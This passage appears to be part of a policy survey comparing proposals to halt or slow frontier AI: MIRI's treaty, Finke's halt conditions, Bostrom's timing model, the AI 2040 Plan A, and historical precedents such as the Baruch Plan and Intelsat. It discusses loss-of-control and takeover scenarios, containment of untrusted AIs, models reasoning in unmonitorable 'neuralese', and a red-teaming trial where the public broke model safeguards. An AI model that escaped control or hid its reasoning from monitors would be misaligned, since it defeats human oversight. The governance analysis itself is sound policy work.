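Countries that stayed out could still rent monitored computing power, but they could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them from members, which would give them a reason to join. If a government or company anywhere tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage or seize its chips, and as a last resort attack its data centres. A member that did so would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed country that had not signed would have made no such promise, so the treaty keeps some of the dangers of deterrence, although its red lines are much clearer.

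A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail, as they did when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

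### A gradual route to the treaty

Governments do not yet want such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to it and beyond in six stages, which they offer as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. Next, they would tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems and give warning of major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world would work on the problems of alignment, misuse, concentrated power and economic disruption. It would build superintelligence only in the sixth.

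The plan has no dates. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If takeoff could begin within two years, the first three stages would have to go much faster than that.

### The costs its authors concede

During a halt, people would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead, which may be the hardest point for US policymakers to accept. Inspectors would see code and data that could include trade secrets, medical records or classified material, and some of it might leak. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor computing and track researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race is more likely than a halt to end in authoritarian rule.

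### How a halt would end

MIRI's treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest that governments could lift the limits once alignment researchers had succeeded for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, controls on misuse were strong, and a cautious, globally monitored project existed to continue development.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that defined when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Most of the treaties' exit rules deal with countries that want to leave early.

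Finke then rates seven possible conditions for raising the limit on training, which would probably happen in several steps. The most important standard is accuracy, meaning whether the condition would show that the danger had fallen. It is followed by sovereignty (how much freedom governments keep), verifiability (whether everyone could tell that the condition had been met) and precedent in earlier treaties.

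| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: limits stay unless all parties agree to end them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
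| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties set the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. Finke considers asking a panel of experts, or requiring that a capable model withstand determined attempts to make it misbehave. In one trial of such a test, people spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and nobody broke through on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people broke through on all ten within five days.

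The easier conditions for ending the halt have other faults. A period without incidents would show only that the systems allowed under the halt were safe, and anyone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause an incident. A fixed end date would encourage developers to prepare for the end of the limits.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before they agreed to cut emissions, but the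 limits on AI would apply from the start.

Governments would find Finke's halt easier to sign than MIRI's treaty, but also easier to leave. Finke's halt ends unless governments agree to extend it, while MIRI's continues unless they agree to relax it. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he prefers a moratorium to a pause because "pause" implies that development will resume automatically. The default matters because governments that still disagreed about the danger after five years might also disagree about an extension.

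### Lives and growth lost to delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. If launching it today has a probability x of killing everyone, average remaining life expectancy becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

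That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. In many cases, the best course in his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. MIRI's treaty would stop development earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because controlling such a system once it exists would be much harder.

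How long a halt can be justified depends on the size of the risk. About 62 million people now die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would save lives overall only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. By the same rough calculation, removing a 10% risk completely would justify a delay of up to about 13 years. Justifying a halt of several decades requires either a higher estimate of the risk, which MIRI's researchers have, or concern for something besides the lives of people now alive.

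Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that people alive today also care about their children's future and about the world not ending, which a sum of life-years does not count. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

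The cost to economic growth also depends on how long the halt lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a delay of up to a year in which a developer works on safety first and then resumes normal progress. In one scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Those figures come from forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A halt of decades would cost much more, even though existing services would continue.

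### Deciding which research to ban

It is often hard to tell in advance whether an idea will make AI more capable in general. A cheaper way to train a medical model might also work for a chatbot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check for banned research but leaves open what exactly to ban. About half the innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The treaty would let anyone own 16 without registering them.

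Scher replies that a ban could slow progress without stopping every experiment. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and testing them at large scale takes more computing power, which is easier to detect. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. The ban would work less well once AI systems did most of the research, because they are easier to copy and hide than people.

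The technical body could refine the definition as difficult cases came up, much as American officials do with nuclear secrets. But a definition that officials can keep changing is also easier to abuse, and Scher warns that governments could use some of the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Rendall and colleagues suggest that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting AI's capabilities.

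### A rush when the limits end

A ban on large training runs would not by itself stop companies from buying chips. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. If four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, developers would resume work at twice their old speed after a one-year halt. Gan also points out that more chips would help anyone cheating during the halt, because a secret project could catch up sooner.

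Governments could reduce the rush by raising the training limit gradually. They could also require developers to spend the extra computing power on safety. In Gan's scenario, a developer that started a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research.

Both measures assume that governments end the halt together and can still enforce rules afterwards. If the agreement collapsed, the size of the rush would depend largely on how many chips had accumulated. MIRI's treaty would restrict research on better chips. It would also let the Executive Council cap chip production, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

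## A supervised slowdown by the United States and China: the AI 2040 plan

MIRI's treaty would stop AI before it can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would let AI become as capable as the best human experts, under American and Chinese supervision, then hold it there for years while those AIs worked on alignment. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo call this Plan A. They wrote it as a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements on the details.

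The same group's *AI 2027* was a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the two governments intervene. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and undermines American plans when it has a reason to. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, objects that readers cannot easily tell what the authors expect from what they hope for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* found that many readers had this problem.

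Kokotajlo described the alternatives in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Under Plan D, for "default", American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the government slows them down by a few months, which uses up the American lead over China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to make the lead last longer. Plan S shuts down frontier development. In the sketches of Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because Washington will not let China verify American compliance.

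### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president offers China a deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. All training of new models stops for about six months. Each country declares where its AI chips are. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The two governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips ensure that new ones go to licensed sites too. AI 2040 estimates that these measures would account for all but one or two per cent of the chips.

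The monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to develop, so engineers would need to start by about 2027 to have it ready for the deal.

Training speeds up again in the early 2030s, under a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still build and sell the models. The US and Chinese governments raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the results. Other countries with AI programmes or chip industries join over a year or two, and the members call themselves the Consortium. Each government, rather than the Consortium, regulates its own companies, and all members can see what the others' companies are doing.

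In the mid-2030s the Consortium stops raising the ceiling, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. Safety in these middle years depends mainly on containing AIs that nobody fully trusts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and the pause continues if they fail. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, plausibly could in a few years.

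Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy. The AIs build superintelligence soon afterwards, although Alexander says the authors chose that timing for the story. He would let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

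Even with the slowdown, the world economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend" gives each American $25,000 in 2033 and, after adjusting for falling prices, $1.6 million in 2035. Growth this fast could start a new arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. The Consortium therefore confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all members can monitor. Ngo doubts that AI would transform the economy this quickly. Mowshowitz also thinks the growth forecasts are optimistic, but that slower growth would not change the plan's advice much.

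The starting date is a bigger problem, because a deal in 2029 could come after the intelligence explosion has started. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By November, he and his colleagues expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about the order of steps, though for a different reason. Ngo persuaded him that the plan wrongly assumes Americans will not regulate AI until China does. He now thinks the United States should regulate AI first and then ask China to match it. He tentatively suggests limiting companies to 20% of their compute for research and training, which may now take about half, and making them use the other 80% to serve customers. He guesses that this limit would slow progress by 25–50%, and thinks the government could impose it almost immediately. He thinks it would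 also slow China, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American companies.

### Why the plan does not call for a halt

AI 2040's main concern about a halt is that it would eventually collapse. The START agreements on nuclear weapons fell apart after about three decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt ended the same way, the race would resume, perhaps during a crisis, and the delay might have achieved little. The plan aims to use the agreement while it lasts.

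Cheating also becomes more dangerous with time. AI 2040 estimates that a government working in secret with a small hidden share of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving. Once a computer of the size a university might own could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could no longer find every such machine. Alexander thinks governments could prevent this only through authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown. He adds that the risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates during a long delay, and that advanced AI might help to prevent them.

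These are good reasons to plan how a halt will end, but weaker reasons to keep making AI more capable in the meantime, as the authors partly concede. They think the best version of a halt would last several years while the world planned a safe way forward, and development would then resume. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their advice, which is to prefer a halt if you expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AIs would add more danger than help. They advise preferring Plan A if you expect the deal to be unstable and think more capable AIs would be safe and useful early on. The authors lean towards Plan A because they think even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, though one of them wrote in the discussion below the announcement that a halt "might even be better".

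### Total research transparency

The AI 2040 plan proposes publishing almost all frontier AI research as it happens, a policy it calls total research transparency. This goes much further than checking compliance, which government inspectors could do without telling the public anything. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, divides data centres into two kinds. Ordinary ones would only run approved models for customers, under separate privacy rules. Research data centres would train new models, and anyone could ask to see their code, experiments and the written reasoning of the AIs working there. Members of the public could also buy computing time in research data centres and run their own tests on half-trained models, with the same access as a company's researchers.

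The main exception is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without supervision. On the scenario's default path, AI that beats top experts arrives only two months before superintelligence, so a stolen model could lead to an intelligence explosion very quickly. Some training data and settings would also stay secret. To make theft harder, the plan limits all information leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second. Copying out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days, so the limit is a serious obstacle only for much larger models. However, every outgoing message also goes into a public archive, where somebody might notice the theft.

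Publication is also supposed to weaken companies' incentive to race. An AI company's main advantage over its competitors is its secret methods, and it gains much less by rushing to find a new one if competitors can see it as soon as it works. AI 2040 gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers think this would make AI harder to monitor, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a competitor does so first. With full publication, each company would know whether anyone else was trying it, and would have to share any advantage it found. If only government auditors could see the research, companies would still have a reason to try neuralese, and also a reason to persuade the auditors that it was safe.

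AI 2040 also predicts that publication would improve regulation. Officials now depend heavily on a company's employees to tell them whether its new model is safe. Under the plan, academics, competitors and members of the public could examine the same evidence and point out mistakes.

The drawback is that secret projects would benefit too. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under their proposal, compared with 47% if companies published only redacted reports and 14% if researchers lived inside sealed sites and could not communicate with the outside world. They call these numbers very rough and say they are not security experts. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They also admit that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results, and that the leading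 companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the idea.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks publishing research would make things worse. Companies and researchers have often shared their best ideas freely, as Google did in 2017 with the design behind today's language models. This openness is one reason the field has moved so fast, and somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and each could use it without the other finding out. Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

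Besides using publication to slow research, AI 2040 would have governments limit progress in algorithms directly, and most gains in capability would come from adding chips. AI 2040 favours chips because, unlike ideas, they do not leak to secret projects. Relying on chips also lets developers use very large models that reason in readable text, when they might otherwise need smaller ones that reason in neuralese. But it means the world builds an enormous number of chips during the slowdown.

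### Mutually assured compute destruction

Those chips would be dangerous if the deal broke down. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is one year away from superintelligence when it signs in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because it would have so much more compute. AI 2040 therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal failed, both countries would return to roughly the amount of compute they had before it.

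AI 2040 suggests giving each country two ways to put the other's data centres out of action, preferably used together. First, each country's chips could be designed to work only while the other country kept sending them a code. Either government could then shut down the other's data centres by withholding the code. Second, since each side might suspect a hidden way around this switch, both countries would build their new data centres where they could not defend them. American ones would go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones to Canada. The hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share of the AI economy. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American data centres in Mongolia, and the United States the Chinese ones in Canada, without either attacking the other's territory. AI 2040 predicts that each owner would destroy its chips before the other could capture them.

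This goes further than MAIM's threats of sabotage because both countries deliberately make their new data centres easy to disable. Each also keeps a reserve of chips, equal to what it had before the deal, out of the other's reach. Making the new data centres easy to disable addresses one of the main doubts about sabotage, which is whether it would work, but leaves open whether either country would do it.

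### The "dry tinder" objection

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson warns that the plan would hold off an intelligence explosion while building up compute that would make a later one faster. Under the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without Plan A if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's model of a one-year pause has a much milder version of the same problem.

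A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so nobody could compress a year of progress into a day. That is probably right, but even a few weeks would leave other governments very little time to respond. Companies would also have published dangerous algorithms that the Consortium had banned, and a government that left the deal could use them immediately, along with the compute that had accumulated. By then, more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

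Davidson sees three weaknesses in the plan to destroy the data centres. Detection might take days, and by then a cheater could have finished its model or copied it elsewhere. The cheater could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for gaps in the monitoring. Destruction might be too slow, because the cheater could fly in troops to defend its data centres or secretly disable the switches in its chips. The plan would also be harder to carry out if there were a third major AI power, such as Europe. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

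The third weakness worries Davidson most. Fear of retaliation, which discourages nuclear attacks, could here stop a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the American data centres would immediately set China back a great deal and might not help it win. The United States would go from having slightly less than twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much, with only the old reserves left. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding quickly. By the 2030s, the two governments would in effect be threatening to destroy most of each other's physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and he expects far greater pressure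 against anything like this.

As one remedy, he considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That might make the threat believable, but it would bring back the dangers of the Soviet "dead hand" system.

Davidson raised this objection with the plan's authors before publication, and their main answer is the threat to destroy data centres. In a supplement on the plan's assumptions, Larsen argues that building so many data centres is wise only if secret projects are a serious danger, which would make moving quickly worthwhile, and if monitoring and destruction are both reliable. Davidson has given reasons to doubt that either is reliable.

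He would instead start by freezing the construction of chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. This has drawbacks too, because software leaks more easily than hardware and smaller models might have to reason in neuralese. He is not sure which approach is safer. But governments that freeze hardware first can add chips later if they need them, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips they had already built. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant mentioned a similar plan that would restrict compute heavily and let algorithms advance, describing it as one of about five that compete with the published version. Its supporters think it might gain 15 to 30 years.

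The objection is weaker if the default path is more dangerous. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk is closer to 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion altogether, a failed Plan A could leave the world much worse off than no plan. Davidson is still sympathetic to the basic idea of slowing down.

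### Disagreements about what to ban

AI 2040 gives an example set in 2031, in which monitoring shows everyone that a Chinese company is close to building AI that keeps learning on the job. This AI would be very valuable, but tests done before release would no longer show what a model could do. Chinese regulators think it is acceptable and American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, the Consortium bans whatever most countries consider unsafe, with more powerful countries counting for more.

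*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticises the plan as half a deal. The plan details how each side could see the other's research and destroy its data centres, but it includes no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. International agreements usually exist to replace some of the arguing and threats with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. The critic suspects the gap is deliberate, because a voting rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote. Without a procedure, there is also little reason to assume that the Consortium would choose as wisely as it does in the story.

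Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement on the present even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the gap could stop governments from signing. They would be accepting a definite danger, a rival's power to cripple their economy, to avoid an uncertain one. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety, as China might if it came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did. And while radar can show that a country has launched missiles, the evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

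Plan A could narrow this gap by borrowing the double veto in MIRI's treaty and banning any new technique until both governments approved it. Either country could then block useful research, but a deadlock would leave the ban in place, and neither side would need to threaten the other's data centres.

A procedure would not help if officials saw a warning and explained it away. AI 2040 treats a dangerous design that passes every safeguard as the most worrying failure. Its accounts of how the plan could go wrong include regulators who defer to companies and leaders who approve weak safety arguments because they want to succeed. In these cases, the monitoring works but people ignore what it shows. The threat to destroy data centres deters a government from cheating, but it would not stop two governments from making the same mistake together. The plan's best answer is publication, because outside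 experts could expose a bad argument and courts could step in. That makes warnings harder to ignore, though leaders with a great deal of money and prestige at stake could still do so.

### The authors' odds

AI 2040 gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks the alternatives are worse because he considers loss of control more likely than not if the current race continues. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the plan who refers to "our" modelling puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%. If both estimates are right, most breakdowns must end without catastrophe, which is hard to believe if Davidson is right about the stockpiled chips.

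Kokotajlo's hope that governments might agree comes partly from about 100 war games his team has run. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

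## A single international project to build advanced AI

Plan A leaves American and Chinese AI companies in business and has each government monitor the other country's companies. A single international project would go further, with several governments jointly owning one developer and banning frontier development anywhere else, so that the developer had no competitor to beat. MIRI's researchers want such a project in place before their proposed halt ends.

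A joint project would not make AI safe by itself. Its managers would still have to decide for everyone how fast to go and which systems not to build. Much therefore depends on how governments design the project. The best-known early design for such a project was for atomic energy.

### The attempt to pool atomic energy

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and part of its government was seriously considering giving them up. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), the group rejected relying only on a promise not to use atomic weapons, even one backed by inspectors, because they thought inspection would fail as long as rival countries ran their own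 dangerous plants.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, run every plant that could make bomb material, and study atomic explosives so that nobody knew more about them than it did. Countries and private firms could still run research reactors and, later, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority. The group wrongly believed that the Authority could treat this fuel to make it useless for bombs.

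Oppenheimer's group wanted an international Authority to own the world's uranium mines so that cheating would be obvious. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where each mine's output went. The Acheson-Lilienthal report explains that if only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation. An international AI project would have the same advantage, because any very large training run outside it would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

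The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. A government that seized those on its own soil would gain little, since other countries would have similar plants. Oppenheimer's group estimated that after a seizure, the government would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it first. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. He said the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole control system was working. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of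 Soviet resources as the first step.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan got no further.

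The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and its research, and that Baruch was asking to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. Inspectors might also have found targets for an American attack. American allies dominated the United Nations, so a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected any international authority to be under American control in practice.

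A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, uses Stalin's papers to show that Stalin let his foreign minister propose international inspections in November 1946. But Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to stop Washington from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly, and may not have wanted an agreement at all. Support in Washington was also weak, partly because many officials expected the monopoly, which ended in August 1949, to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policymaking would not have rescued the plan.

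AI would be harder to pool in some ways. Private companies already build it and earn money from it, and governments have seen no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the lack of agreement about the danger and the slowness of institutions among the criticisms of nuclear models for AI. More encouragingly, the episode shows that a government with a monopoly can adopt an official policy of giving it up, at least on its own terms. But the leading country wanted to keep its weapons until it trusted the system, while the country behind would not open up until the leader disarmed. Any AI project that includes both the United States and China would face a similar problem.

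### CERN, the Manhattan Project and Intelsat

People who propose a joint AI project often model it on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

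| Model | Purpose | Owner | Who decides | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Basic science | Its member countries | A council in which each country has one vote | Everyone, through open publication |
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | The US government, with Britain as a junior partner | The US government | The US armed forces |
| Intelsat | Commercial telephone and television links | Its members | A committee whose members' votes depend on how much they use the network | Members, who pay for the service and share the returns |

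CERN's openness would suit AI safety research, which governments mostly want others to have, but would be a poor fit for frontier development because covert projects would benefit, as they would under Plan A. The Manhattan Project had the necessary secrecy, but its purpose was to produce a weapon for one side. Hadshar and MacAskill prefer the comparison with Intelsat because they expect people to use AGI, like satellites, mainly for business, though both technologies also have military importance.

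### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It had a large technical lead, and COMSAT, the company Congress created to run the project, easily raised $200 million from investors. President Kennedy's government wanted partners anyway. It hoped to impress developing countries and win them over from the Soviet Union, which was ahead in the space race. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would mostly have served rich countries.

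Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and only two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement. American negotiators had avoided the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

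Members' votes depended on how much they were likely to use the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted American domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as countries joined, but the agreement limited new members to 17% in total and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

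The United States still could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

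Intelsat's members put in capital and paid to use its satellites. In return, they received a share of the profits, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

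They also got a promise that everyone would renegotiate later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's right to manage the network, and made separate regional systems easier to set up. The Soviet Union's rival network, launched in 1971, stayed small. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables eventually weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

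The main lessons Hadshar and MacAskill take from this are that governments can build an important technology together, and that a country that leads in it may gain more by sharing control than by building it alone. The interim agreement took two years, which would be barely fast enough to matter if takeoff is near.

The comparison with satellites is weakest on military value. The United States would be more reluctant to share AGI, and its export laws might restrict sharing. But allies have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, because nobody can currently replace the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan or the chip-making machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands.

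The promise to renegotiate would also be harder to trust with AI. Washington agreed to give up some influence over Intelsat later because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. As Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge, the American lead in AI might grow instead. Intelsat's other members could still refuse to route calls through its satellites, but a country that controlled AGI might soon need nothing from its partners.

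### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill turned the idea into a specific proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He expects many of the details to be wrong, but includes them to show how such a project might work. He wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down or pause during an intelligence explosion. He also wants to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence.

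The nine founders would be democracies. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. He assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he would encourage China to invest, as other countries and large companies could. He calls this arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries real influence.

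Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would provide 52% of the capital and get 52% of the votes, while the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Later investors could buy 23%, though companies would get profits without votes. The remaining 10% would go to all countries that kept the rules, half split equally and half by population.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but he accepts that because it would give the project a long enough lead to stop when it needs to. It would be very expensive, since on current trends the largest training run would cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

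Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. That is a thousand times the limit in MIRI's treaty. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill explains that the rule targets research ability because he would like to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. He is not sure that developers can separate them.

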